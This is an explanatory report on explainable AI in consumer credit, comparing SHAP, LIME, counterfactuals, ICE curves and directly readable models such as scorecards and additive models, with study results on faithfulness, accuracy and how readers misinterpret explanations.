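# Explainable AI in Finance: Whether People Understand and Rightly Trust Credit and Risk Models

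## How lenders explain credit models, and to whom

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods for explaining why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Lenders apply these methods to the models that help them decide who gets a loan, a credit card or an overdraft. Researchers study whether the explanations describe the model correctly, and whether readers understand them and act well on them.

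An applicant knows more about her own finances than the bank does. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on credit scoring and European law, describes scoring as a central response to that gap. A credit model uses pieces of information about the applicant, called features, such as income or missed payments. From these it estimates the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower will fail to repay as agreed. Some lenders use this probability directly, while others convert it into a score, usually one on which a higher number means a lower risk.

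The lender turns the estimate into a decision by setting a cut-off. A bank might refuse everyone whose predicted chance of default is 10% or more. If it raised the cut-off to 12%, it would approve more people and accept more defaults without changing the model. A refusal therefore depends on both the prediction and the cut-off, but XAI methods explain the model and not why the bank chose that cut-off.

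The simplest credit model is a scorecard, which is a table of points. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, publishes one for its new score, which runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of points for twelve criteria. One criterion is the age of the applicant's oldest credit card. A person with no credit card gets 24 points. A person with a first card gets none for six months, then 14, then 23 after a year, rising to 81 at fifteen years. Taking out a first card therefore lowers the score on this criterion by 24 points, and a year later the cardholder is still one point below where she began. Anyone can find this rule in the table, odd as it may look, and check the sum by hand. By SCHUFA's count, only around a quarter of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched to the new one, and banks generally need their supervisor's approval first.

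Other models have no such table. Gradient-boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones, and their combined output is the prediction. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Both can capture feature interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, as when a large existing debt hardly matters for someone on a steady salary but matters a great deal for someone whose income varies from month to month. A scorecard that only adds points cannot do this unless its designers include the combination as a separate criterion.

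Complex models are common in finance. Gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported uses of AI in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms. Of the firms that used AI, 81% had some explainability method and 64% used Shapley values, the idea behind the SHAP method described below. These figures cover every use of AI, from cybersecurity to insurance, so they show how familiar firms are with the tools but not how often refused borrowers see the results. In the same survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI had only a "partial understanding" of the technology, largely because they had bought models from outside suppliers.

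### One refusal, four explanations

With a scorecard, the table of points can serve as the explanation. With boosted trees or a neural network, the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which is a description of the model's output that a separate method produces after training. Suppose Dana applies for a loan. She is using 82% of her credit card limits, missed one payment in the past year and opened a new account four months ago. The bank's boosted-tree model puts her chance of default at 14%, and the bank refuses her because its cut-off is 10%. Here is how four common kinds of explanation would describe that refusal (all the figures are invented).

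| Explanation | Content in Dana's case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The average prediction is 6% and hers is 14%. Card use adds 4 percentage points, the missed payment 3 and the new account 2; her income takes off 1. | Why does this prediction differ from the average one? |
| Counterfactual | With card use at 49% and everything else the same, the bank would have approved her. | What change to her features would have reversed the decision? |
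| ICE curve | As card use goes from 0 to 100%, her predicted risk stays at 7% up to 30% use, reaches 10% at 50% use and 14% at 80%, then levels off. | How does her own prediction move when one feature varies? |
| Decision rule | If card use is above 60% and the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse. | Which conditions are enough for a refusal, for her and for others like her? |

All four can be true of the same model at the same time. They still invite different conclusions, some of them wrong.

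The ICE curve shows that clearing her cards would bring Dana from 14% to 7%. The attribution shows card use adding 4 points, so if she simply subtracted them, she would expect 10%, which still means a refusal. The results differ because the 4 points compare her card use with that of typical applicants, many of whom also carry a balance, while the curve compares it with zero. SHAP, the best-known attribution method, uses a rule from game theory to divide the gap between one prediction and an average among the features. Bauer and colleagues stress that a positive SHAP value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction. They add that the split depends on the group of people chosen for the comparison, a choice that the applicant never sees.

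Counterfactuals appeal largely because they are closer to advice, but a decision rarely has only one. Dana might also have got her loan with no missed payment and no new account, though she cannot go back and make the payment on time. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, Bob scores 640, which is too low for approval. He would score above 700 with a higher income, with lower card use, or with both fewer new accounts and a longer credit history. Somebody has to choose which of these Bob sees, and the white paper warns that a bank may pick the ones that put the responsibility on him and leave out any that point to an unlawful pattern in the model.

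To draw an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, a program copies Dana's record many times, changes only the card use in each copy, runs the model on every copy and plots the results. The other features stay at Dana's values, so another applicant's curve may have a quite different shape if the model contains interactions between features. Some copies may also describe very rare applicants, such as someone with a maxed-out card and no other sign of financial strain.

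People tend to read these curves as a ranking of which features matter most. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports this from interviews with nine people about a neural network that was trained on home-equity loan data but presented to them as a model for credit card limit increases. Participants generally understood what an explanation stated directly. When they wanted information it didn't contain, they often made a plausible assumption about how the explanation worked, and treated the look of an ICE curve as evidence of importance. A steep curve shows that the prediction is sensitive to that feature somewhere along its range, but not how much of Dana's 8-point gap the feature accounts for. A conclusion that the reader draws but the explanation doesn't support is called an out-of-scope inference. The interviews can show how this mistake arises, but nine are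 too few to show how common it is.

The decision rule can also mislead. Dana could read "above 60%", pay her cards down to 58% and apply again. Her ICE curve puts her at about 11% there, so the bank would still refuse her. The rule lists conditions that are enough for a refusal, but avoiding them does not guarantee approval. When a program extracts a rule from a complex model, the rule is also only an approximation, and a short sentence leaves out its exceptions.

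All four share a limit. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) notes in its glossary that "explanation" in this field generally means understanding how a model works, not how the world works. Paying down a card may change the model's prediction for Dana without making her more likely to repay.

### The readers

Applicants want to know whether the lender made a mistake, whether they have grounds to contest the decision, and what they could do differently. Loan officers must decide whether to follow the model in the case in front of them. Both need a local explanation, which explains a single prediction.

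Risk managers are responsible for the whole loan book. The CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report from the investment profession's main credentialing body, lists scenario analysis and stress tests among the tools they depend on. Model validators check models that other people built, and supervisors are the public authorities that oversee the bank. All three groups mostly need global explanations, which describe how the model behaves across many applicants. A supervisor looking for discrimination has little use for Dana's counterfactual, because one case cannot reveal a pattern. Averages over thousands of attributions might reveal one, but Dana would learn almost nothing from them about her own refusal.

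Expertise varies within these groups too. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty finance professionals for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* and describe the typical business user as numerate but not an AI specialist. Such users have little need for the mechanics of gradient boosting; they need an explanation they can put in a file note or use to answer a regulator's question. Some institutions now use language models to turn SHAP values into plain prose for call-centre staff and relationship managers. Evite and colleagues warn that this prose can be plausible without matching what the model computed.

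### Faithfulness, comprehension, trust and reliance

That danger concerns faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the model's actual workings. Researchers can often test faithfulness without human participants. Comprehension means that readers draw correct conclusions from the explanation, including about what it cannot tell them. Trust is the reader's stated or felt confidence in the model. Appropriate reliance is the behaviour of following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

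Any one of these can occur without the other three. Take Ben, a loan officer who sees an explanation next to every prediction. On Monday he gets a faithful SHAP chart, but he misreads it by subtracting, as Dana did, has no confidence in the model, and approves a borrower who later defaults. On Tuesday a faulty text generator wrongly attributes a refusal to low income when the cause was missed payments. Ben understands the text, including what it leaves out, but he still dislikes the model and overrides another correct refusal. By Wednesday a colleague has persuaded him to trust the model. He skims an explanation that is wrong, misunderstands it, and follows the model's recommendation to approve a bad loan. On Thursday the bank gives him a list of the kinds of application on which the model has a poor record. He overrides the model on those and follows it on the rest. Most of his decisions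 turn out well, although he ignores the explanations, which are still wrong, and feels uneasy about the arrangement.

Thursday is more plausible than it may sound. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* defines reliance as practical dependence that rests on consistent performance and doesn't require understanding the mechanism. But a bank has trouble building the record that Ben used, because it usually never finds out when someone it refused would have repaid.

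Much of the case for XAI assumes that a good explanation brings understanding, and that understanding brings trust. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) calls the link between understanding and trust intuitive but perhaps incomplete, because people may also need trust where explanation is hard. More trust also doesn't help when the model is wrong. The CFA Institute report identifies uncritical trust in AI outputs and explanations as a problem in itself.

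The points on SCHUFA's scorecard add up to the score, so there is little doubt that the scorecard explains the score faithfully. Yet *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), collects complaints from the spring of 2026 by people who could not tell why their rating had dropped, or who could tell and thought the reason absurd. One objected that the credit card criterion rewards living on credit for as long as possible. Older cards do earn more points, but the criterion measures the age of the card, not how much its owner borrows. vzbv selected striking cases and warns that they do not show how common such complaints are, but they do show that publishing a simple model does not guarantee that people will understand or trust it.

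A good result on one measure does not establish a good result on another. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a study by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of how to explain AI's role in credit decisions, reported people's judgement, confidence and comprehension separately.

### Four views of what lenders should do

Some people think lenders should keep their complex models and explain them after training, with methods whose faithfulness experts can check. Opponents want lenders to use directly readable models, such as scorecards or sums of curves, so that readers can understand the model without a second method to explain it. Others care less about the type of model than about whether the explanation suits its reader, which is close to what Evite and colleagues call "ease of understanding". A fourth group starts from the refused applicant's right to challenge the decision, and values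 explanations that help her find and correct errors.

A lender could combine several of these views, which differ mainly on questions of fact. Defenders of post-hoc explanation and defenders of readable models disagree about how much accuracy a simpler model loses. If readers regularly misread feature interactions, a faithful explanation can still mislead them, and so can a readable model that contains interactions. The argument based on applicants' right to challenge decisions is weaker if applicants cannot spot a wrong decision even with an explanation. Explanations for loan staff have to improve their decisions, not just their confidence. How well lenders can fit explanations to different readers depends a good deal on whether training or better design can reduce misreading.

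## The case for explaining complex models after training

Defenders of post-hoc explanation argue that a lender should pick the most accurate model it can validate and explain it afterwards. A lender that ranks its applicants more accurately can approve more people who will repay and lose less to people who won't. If it switches to a cruder model because that model is easier to read, applicants are harmed too, since the cruder model refuses people who would have repaid.

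### How much accuracy is at stake

Bowden, Cummins and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Financial Risk Management*, call a trade-off between performance and explainability "inevitable". In credit, the measured gap in performance is often modest. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), by the US non-profit research centre FinRegLab, compared logistic regression, the statistical model behind most scorecards, with XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees. FinRegLab tested the models on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. With the same data, the boosted trees improved predictive accuracy by up to 2%, which allowed more approvals. The boosted model that used both credit bureau and bank account data predicted best overall and in every subgroup.

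The gain can look much larger on another measure. *Explainable artificial intelligence for credit scoring in banking* (Melsom, Vennerød and colleagues, 2022) compared a Norwegian savings bank's own logistic regression with LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, on 50,000 monthly customer records, only 2% of which ended in default. LightGBM's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, was 1% higher. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the borrowers flagged as risky really default, was 19% higher. The second measure matters more when defaults are rare, but the test set contained only about 200 defaults, so the 19% is a rough figure.

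Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, found a bigger gap on old loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.27 for logistic regression and 0.38 for XGBoost. The gap may be bigger partly because the LendingClub baseline was less carefully prepared than that of the Norwegian bank, which had reshaped its features by hand to suit logistic regression. All three comparisons leave out the more flexible kinds of directly readable model, which their defenders say close most of the gap.

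Explaining a model after training is also convenient. Methods such as SHAP can work just by running applicants' data through a model and recording the outputs. A bank can therefore keep the same explanation software and notice templates when it replaces logistic regression with boosted trees, or boosted trees with a neural network. It can also explain a supplier's model without seeing the code. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) even ran SHAP on language models that read a loan application as text and estimated the chance of repayment. This took about 440 queries per applicant.

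### Dividing a prediction among the features

SHAP treats a prediction as a payout that several players earned together. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing such a payout. For feature $j$, the rule gives

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the share of feature $j$, $N$ is the set of all features and $M$ is the number of features. The sum runs over every group $S$ of features that leaves out $j$, including the empty group, and $|S|$ is the size of the group. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest are "absent", so the square bracket is the change in output when $j$ joins the group. An exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which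 exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$.

A small invented case makes this easier to follow. Suppose a model uses only card use and missed payments, and "absent" means that a feature keeps the value of some approved applicant whose risk is 5%. Giving that person the refused applicant's card use raises the risk to 8%. Giving her only the missed payments raises it to 7%, and both together raise it to 14%. Card use therefore adds 3 percentage points if it goes first and 7 if it goes second, an average of 5. Missed payments add 2 or 6, an average of 4. The shares sum to the 9-point gap. (The order matters because the two features interact, and the averaging splits their joint effect between them.)

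Melsom and colleagues cite a 1985 proof that only Shapley values have three properties. The attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference ("local accuracy"). A missing feature gets zero ("missingness"). If the model changes so that a feature has more impact, that feature's attribution does not fall ("consistency"). This is an advantage for a regulated business, because a model validator can check the sum and the bank can give a principled reason for how it divided the gap.

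But the proof takes $v$ as given, so someone still has to decide what values to use for the absent features. One option is to average over people who resemble the applicant on the features already in the group. Another is to draw the absent values from a background population without regard to the known ones. The simplest is to copy them from one reference applicant, as in the example above. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) recommend this last method, called Baseline Shapley, for explaining refusals. All six authors worked at the US bank Wells Fargo. With $M$ features the method needs $2^M$ runs of the model, or about a million for 20 features, which they consider manageable.

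LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the model on each and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they describe how the model's output changes when that applicant's data change slightly. Nair and colleagues object that a refused applicant's data may differ greatly from those of anyone the bank would approve, and that a formula that fits well for small changes may fit badly for changes that large.

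### From attributions to a refusal notice

A US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, with specific reasons included or available on request. Nair and colleagues show how to derive those reasons from a model, using a neural network trained on ten features of 50,000 simulated credit card customers. The bank in their example refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%.

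The bank first chooses the reference applicant. Many lenders use someone with nearly the best possible value on every feature, according to Nair and colleagues, who think the median or another percentile is more reasonable. The bank could also use the nearest point at which it would approve this applicant, which turns the reference into a counterfactual, or the nearest such point she could reach by changing only features within her control. Their example uses the 75th percentile of each feature, which gives a reference risk of 1.6%.

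Next the bank measures the gap, usually in log odds (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment), because many credit models add up effects on that scale. The first refused applicant has a risk of 29.4%, or −0.88 in log odds. The reference is at −4.12, so the gap is 3.24, which baseline Shapley then divides.

The bank should also group closely related features before dividing the gap. When Nair and colleagues treated every feature separately for the second refused applicant, whose risk is 85.8%, three of her four largest contributions were different measures of late payment. A notice with four reasons would have given nearly the same reason three times. Separate treatment also forces the program to score people who cannot exist, such as someone with accounts 60 days late and none 30 days late. After grouping, the shares of the gap were as follows.

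| Group of features | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Recent credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| Late payments | 0.0% | 75.7% |
| Balances owed | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Share of available credit used | 0.5% | −0.3% |

The last step is to drop the negative contributions, which worked in the applicant's favour, rank the rest and put the largest into words. The first applicant's reasons would be a short credit history and then too many recent inquiries. Someone still has to choose the wording. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a large contribution from a "revolving credit" group does not show whether the notice should mention a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them.

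Nair and colleagues set conditions on the complex models they defend. They want the predicted risk never to fall as late payments rise, because if a model rewarded late payment, a faithful explanation would give a reason no bank could justify. This restriction didn't hurt performance here, as their constrained network had an ROC area of 0.797 on new data, against 0.787 for the unconstrained one. They also want risk to change smoothly with each feature, and admit that boosted trees, whose predictions change in small jumps, fall short of this.

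### Checking an explainer against a known answer

It is hard to tell whether an explanation of a complex model is faithful, because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, avoided this problem by explaining models that are sums of separate terms. The formula gives each term's true contribution, which a perfect explainer should reproduce.

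Carmichael and Scheirer ran one of their tests on home equity credit line data released by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. They measured error as cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions have the same proportions and 1 when they are unrelated. SHAP's error was 0.003 and LIME's was 0.949 on a sum of smooth curves, and 0.001 and 0.193 on a neural network built as a sum of smaller networks. They first converted LIME's coefficients into contributions, so a difference in units does not explain the gap. But the test suits SHAP better, because LIME's slopes are meant to describe small changes near one applicant.

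This is good evidence that SHAP can recover what a model does, at least when the model is a sum. On 2,000 artificial models, every explainer got worse as the number of features grew, and as interactions increased in number and involved more features. The test was also lenient about interactions. If a term combined income and debt, Carmichael and Scheirer added up the explainer's figures for income and debt and compared the total with the term, so they never checked the split between the two. They conclude that people should not expect an explainer that struggles with sums to do well on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions. SHAP did best on models that a bank could have read without it, which is awkward for defenders of post-hoc explanation.

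### Why two explainers can disagree

Two analysts at the same bank could explain the same refusal and arrive at different main reasons. One of them may have used a bad approximation, but exact calculations can disagree too. LIME measures a slope while SHAP measures a share of a gap, and SHAP's results also depend on what it means for a feature to be "absent". *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that different Shapley definitions spread the credit over more or fewer features and differ in how well they preserve each feature's effect on the prediction. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that, as two features become indistinguishable, even their exact Shapley attributions need not converge, so two almost identical measures of debt could have quite different scores.

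Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the reasons given for a refusal depend on the choice of reference applicants. They trained boosted trees on simulated credit records and refused the riskiest 20%. In each run, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with people who had only just passed, once using 50 chosen at random and once using the 50 whom the model's trees treated as most similar to the applicant. The leading reason for refusal differed between the two comparisons for 32% of the refused applicants.

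In the most striking case they found, the leading reason for an applicant's result changed with the comparison group, although the applicant and the model stayed the same. The applicant had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $30,800. The randomly drawn group also used 53% of their limits on average, and nearly half of them had no late payments. Compared with this group, late payment accounted for more than the whole gap and card use for none of it. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card use became the leading reason.

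Defenders reply that both answers are correct because they answer different questions, and that the bank should choose one reference group, record the choice and use it for everybody. Sudjianto and Burakov's other results support this. With the references fixed, the leading reason from the trained model matched the one from the true formula behind the simulated data for 93% of applicants. Models built with two other boosted-tree programs matched the trained model's leading reason for 94 to 97%. A bank can also measure the remaining instability. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes a test that compares SHAP feature rankings across 100 copies of a credit card default model, each trained from a different random starting point.

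The reply answers the objection that attributions are arbitrary numbers, but it lets the bank choose the reference group, and no property of Shapley values determines which group is right. A bank could pick the group that produces the most convenient reasons, and a refused applicant would have no way of noticing.

### Language models as translators and as explainers

A language model that turns SHAP values into prose for a lender must preserve the ranking of the features. Geng and colleagues tested whether language models could do this, and also whether they could do without SHAP. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2011, with 24 features. For 500 test loans, split evenly between correct and incorrect predictions of each kind, they ranked the features by their contribution to the prediction, using SHAP for XGBoost and coefficient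 times feature value for the logistic regression. They tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which have since been succeeded by stronger models.

As translators, the models received the ranked list and had to return it in the same order. They made one error in 3,000 outputs, when Claude wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" where the list had "Years". That mistake would be serious in a real notice, but the error rate is very low. However, the task was close to copying, because the prompt required the models to reproduce the names exactly and add nothing. The result therefore doesn't show how the models perform when they write sentences about why a feature mattered or the direction of its effect.

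When used as explainers, the models were given the borrower's details and the predicted risk but no ranking, and had to name the four features that mattered most. In one version, they were also given two worked examples, the riskiest and the safest loans in the training data. The table shows the average share of the four named features that matched the reference.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
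|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would match about 17% of the time, so several of these results are no better than guessing and three are clearly worse. Claude without examples got none of the logistic regression's four features right for 381 of the 500 loans. Even GPT-4-turbo with examples got all four right for only 13 loans. The measure used to judge the answers may partly explain the poor results for the logistic regression, because multiplying coefficient by value does not subtract an average as SHAP does. This explanation does not apply to the XGBoost results.

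Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models fell back on general ideas about credit risk. XGBoost's reasons were often more peculiar. For the riskiest loan in its training data, made to a small business owner with a credit score above 760, the top reason was the purpose of the loan. A stronger language model might guess better, but one borrower's details and one probability are not enough to work out how a particular model weighs its features. The language model would have to run the credit model on altered applications, as SHAP does.

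AlMarri and colleagues found a similar problem when the language model made the prediction itself. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, generated an explanation that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. A customer would find this sensible, but SHAP showed that high ratios raised the model's own estimates of repayment. The explanation came from a separate prompt about the feature in general, so it was perhaps closer to textbook knowledge than to an account of any one prediction.

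### A faithful reason can still puzzle its reader

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can therefore fairly argue that SHAP describes a model well enough to produce consistent reasons, provided the reference group is fixed and the model is sensibly constrained. These tests did not measure whether people understand those reasons, because none of them involved showing an explanation to a reader.

The applicant with the late account and the $30,800 limit had held credit for more than 24 years. When the applicant was compared with the randomly drawn group, this long history counted as a disadvantage and was the second-largest reason for the refusal. The attribution was correct, because Sudjianto and Burakov had built an interaction into their simulated data that made people with short histories less risky when their card use was high. But an applicant who saw "length of credit history" on a notice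 would probably conclude that 24 years was too short, or that the bank had confused their file with someone else's.

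## The case for models that can be read directly

Opponents of post-hoc explanation think a bank should not need a second program to find out why its own model refused someone. The best-known argument for this view is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, instead of black boxes that need a separate explanation. She counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if it is secret, so even a short scorecard is a black box if the credit bureau does not disclose it.

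### Why Rudin rejects explanations

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a model completely would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know when.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs while relying on features the model doesn't use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history, such a formula could match the score well even if COMPAS never used race.

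This argument works best against explanations that imitate a model, such as LIME's local formula or an extracted rule. SHAP divides a single prediction among the features, and an exact calculation correctly computes the quantity SHAP defines. But a reader sees only each feature's share of a joint effect, not that the features acted together. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves that SHAP values can settle every hypothesis about a class of models only if those models contain no feature interactions.

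Enouen and Liu turn this into a practical test. An analyst trains a second model, a sum of one-feature curves, on the same data. If it is as accurate as the black box, SHAP can generally be trusted on that data. That result is awkward for a lender that wants to keep its black box, because it means a readable model predicts just as well.

Rudin adds that people often have information that the model doesn't use. A loan officer who hears that an applicant has just cleared a debt can check whether the points on a scorecard already reflect it. With a black box, she has to guess how far to adjust the estimate. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, most forms will contain at least one error.

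She calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict. When the features are meaningful and the data is carefully prepared, she says, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Researchers found faults in the data by reading the models, and correcting those faults improved accuracy much more than changing the method did.

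Rudin suggests a rule against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She names credit scoring as a possible target for such rules. She also concedes that readable models take more work to build and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them.

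### From points to curves

A scorecard gives a fixed number of points to each range of a feature, so its predictions move in steps. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each column of points with a curve. An additive model with pairwise terms also includes a few two-feature surfaces to capture interactions:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)\in P} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of default, so the left-hand side is the log odds. $\beta_0$ is the intercept, the same starting value for everyone. $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $x_j$ is the applicant's value on that feature. $P$ is a short list of feature pairs, and $f_{jk}$ is the surface for features $j$ and $k$, which analysts usually draw as a heatmap.

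The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), part of Microsoft's free InterpretML package, fits this formula with boosted trees. The program takes one feature, fits a small tree to the error that remains, adds a fraction of that tree to the model and moves to the next feature. It may cycle through the features thousands of times. Each tree uses only one feature, so the card-use trees add up to a single card-use curve. The program can then fit the pairs in the same way. Each XGBoost tree can mix several features, so XGBoost's trees don't add up to one curve per feature.

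Suppose Dana's bank replaced its boosted trees with an additive model. The table, again using invented figures, shows her current score and her score with card use cut from 82% to 49%.

| Term | Card use at 82% | Card use at 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.75 | −2.75 |
| Card-use curve | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| Missed-payment curve | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| New-account curve | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Income curve | −0.10 | −0.10 |
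| Surface for card use and missed payment | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| Total (log odds) | −1.82 | −2.25 |
| Chance of default | 14% | 9.5% |

The model adds up these same numbers, so there is no question that they are faithful to it. But Dana has to read the surface as well as the card-use curve. From the curve alone, she would expect her risk to fall to 10.7%, which is still too high for approval, but the bank would actually approve her.

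Some choices remain even in a model this open. The bank still needs a reference applicant to decide which term was the main reason for a refusal, as it does with SHAP. How effects are divided between curves and surfaces is also partly a convention. A designer could raise the card-use curve at some level of use and lower the surface by the same amount there without changing any prediction. Enouen and Liu describe the search for a standard division as a longstanding problem for additive models.

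### The home equity data and the 2018 challenge

Much of the evidence that readable models are accurate enough for credit comes from one dataset. In 2018 FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit (HELOCs), which let homeowners borrow against the value of their homes. FICO invited researchers to predict repayment and explain their models. Each application has 23 features from credit bureau records. The outcome is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind at any point in the first 24 months, and about half did.

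IBM's entry had two rules with three conditions each. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO gave data scientists who knew the field the entries' explanations without the predictions, and asked them to work out what each model would predict. IBM's rules scored highest. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) objects that this kind of task does not require good explanations, since an unreadable algorithm that predicted well could also solve it.

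Rudin was part of a Duke team whose entry won a separate FICO award. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's model, which sorts the 23 features into ten groups, estimates risk from each group, and combines the ten estimates in a weighted sum. One feature is an outside risk rating on which higher numbers are safer. Every applicant with a rating starts at −1.094 points. The model adds 0.768 if the rating is below 81, another 0.595 if it is also below 76, 0.748 more if it is below 71, and 0.782 more if it is below 64. A rating of 73 therefore gives 0.269 points, and a rating of 33 gives 1.799. The team allowed no negative additions, so a better rating can never raise the predicted risk.

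The model did at least as well as the black boxes that Chen and colleagues tested it against.

| Model | Accuracy | ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's model with ten groups | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Additive model without groups | 73.6% | 0.805 |
| XGBoost, features cut into the same ranges | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Small neural network, same ranges | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original features | 70.9% | 0.782 |

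The first four models differ in accuracy by less than a percentage point, while each model's accuracy varied by about two points between test samples. Dividing the features into ranges helped XGBoost more than any change of model did, which fits Rudin's view that data preparation matters most. The Duke team had said in its original challenge paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), that most algorithms tend to perform almost equally well on data like these, where each feature is meaningful by itself.

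This is still a small dataset in which half the borrowers got into serious trouble, so it is weak evidence about a bank where 2% default. Complex models do perform better on some other datasets. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, a readable model that draws separate curves for different kinds of case, such as one card-use curve for people with missed payments and another for people without. Across 24 datasets, CALM closed only about a third of the performance gap between plain additive models and XGBoost.

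### Cutting 87 features to ten

A model with 87 curves is readable only in principle. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, propose using a black-box model to help choose a smaller set of features. The bank trains XGBoost on every feature, ranks the features by their SHAP values, and trains a readable model on the top ten or twenty. It then refines the selection with correlation checks and expert judgement. The SHAP values help developers choose features and are not shown to applicants.

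Schwartz and colleagues tried this on LendingClub loans with a default rate of about 20%. They trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on later ones, which is closer to real use than a random split. With all the features, the area under the ROC curve was 0.674 for the EBM, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression. The EBM scored 0.672 with the top 20 features, and they found no substantial improvement beyond ten.

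The shorter model lost almost no performance, but XGBoost had little advantage to begin with. Logistic regression was nearly as good, though Schwartz and colleagues had not tuned XGBoost extensively. The areas under the precision-recall curve were also close, at 0.339 for logistic regression and 0.344 for XGBoost, whereas Geng and colleagues had found a wide gap on older loans from the same lender. How much performance a simpler model loses seems to depend heavily on which loans a team uses and how it prepares them.

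Interactions also added little. Including nine pairwise terms improved the F1 score by at most 0.4%. This score combines the share of defaulters a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that lenders can sometimes leave interactions out. A bank that finds the same in its own data can use a model made only of curves, so Dana would have no interaction surface to overlook.

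### Readable to whom?

Even a single curve can be hard to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people about 144 such curves and found that the number of kinks predicted how much mental effort a curve seemed to take.

The reasons a readable model produces can be cryptic too. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the Duke tool listed four main factors. The first was "MaxDelq2PublicRecLast12M is 6 or less", a code for the applicant's worst recent late payment. The third was that her accounts had been open for 48 months or less on average. The fourth was that this average was 69 months or less, which adds no information because it follows from the third.

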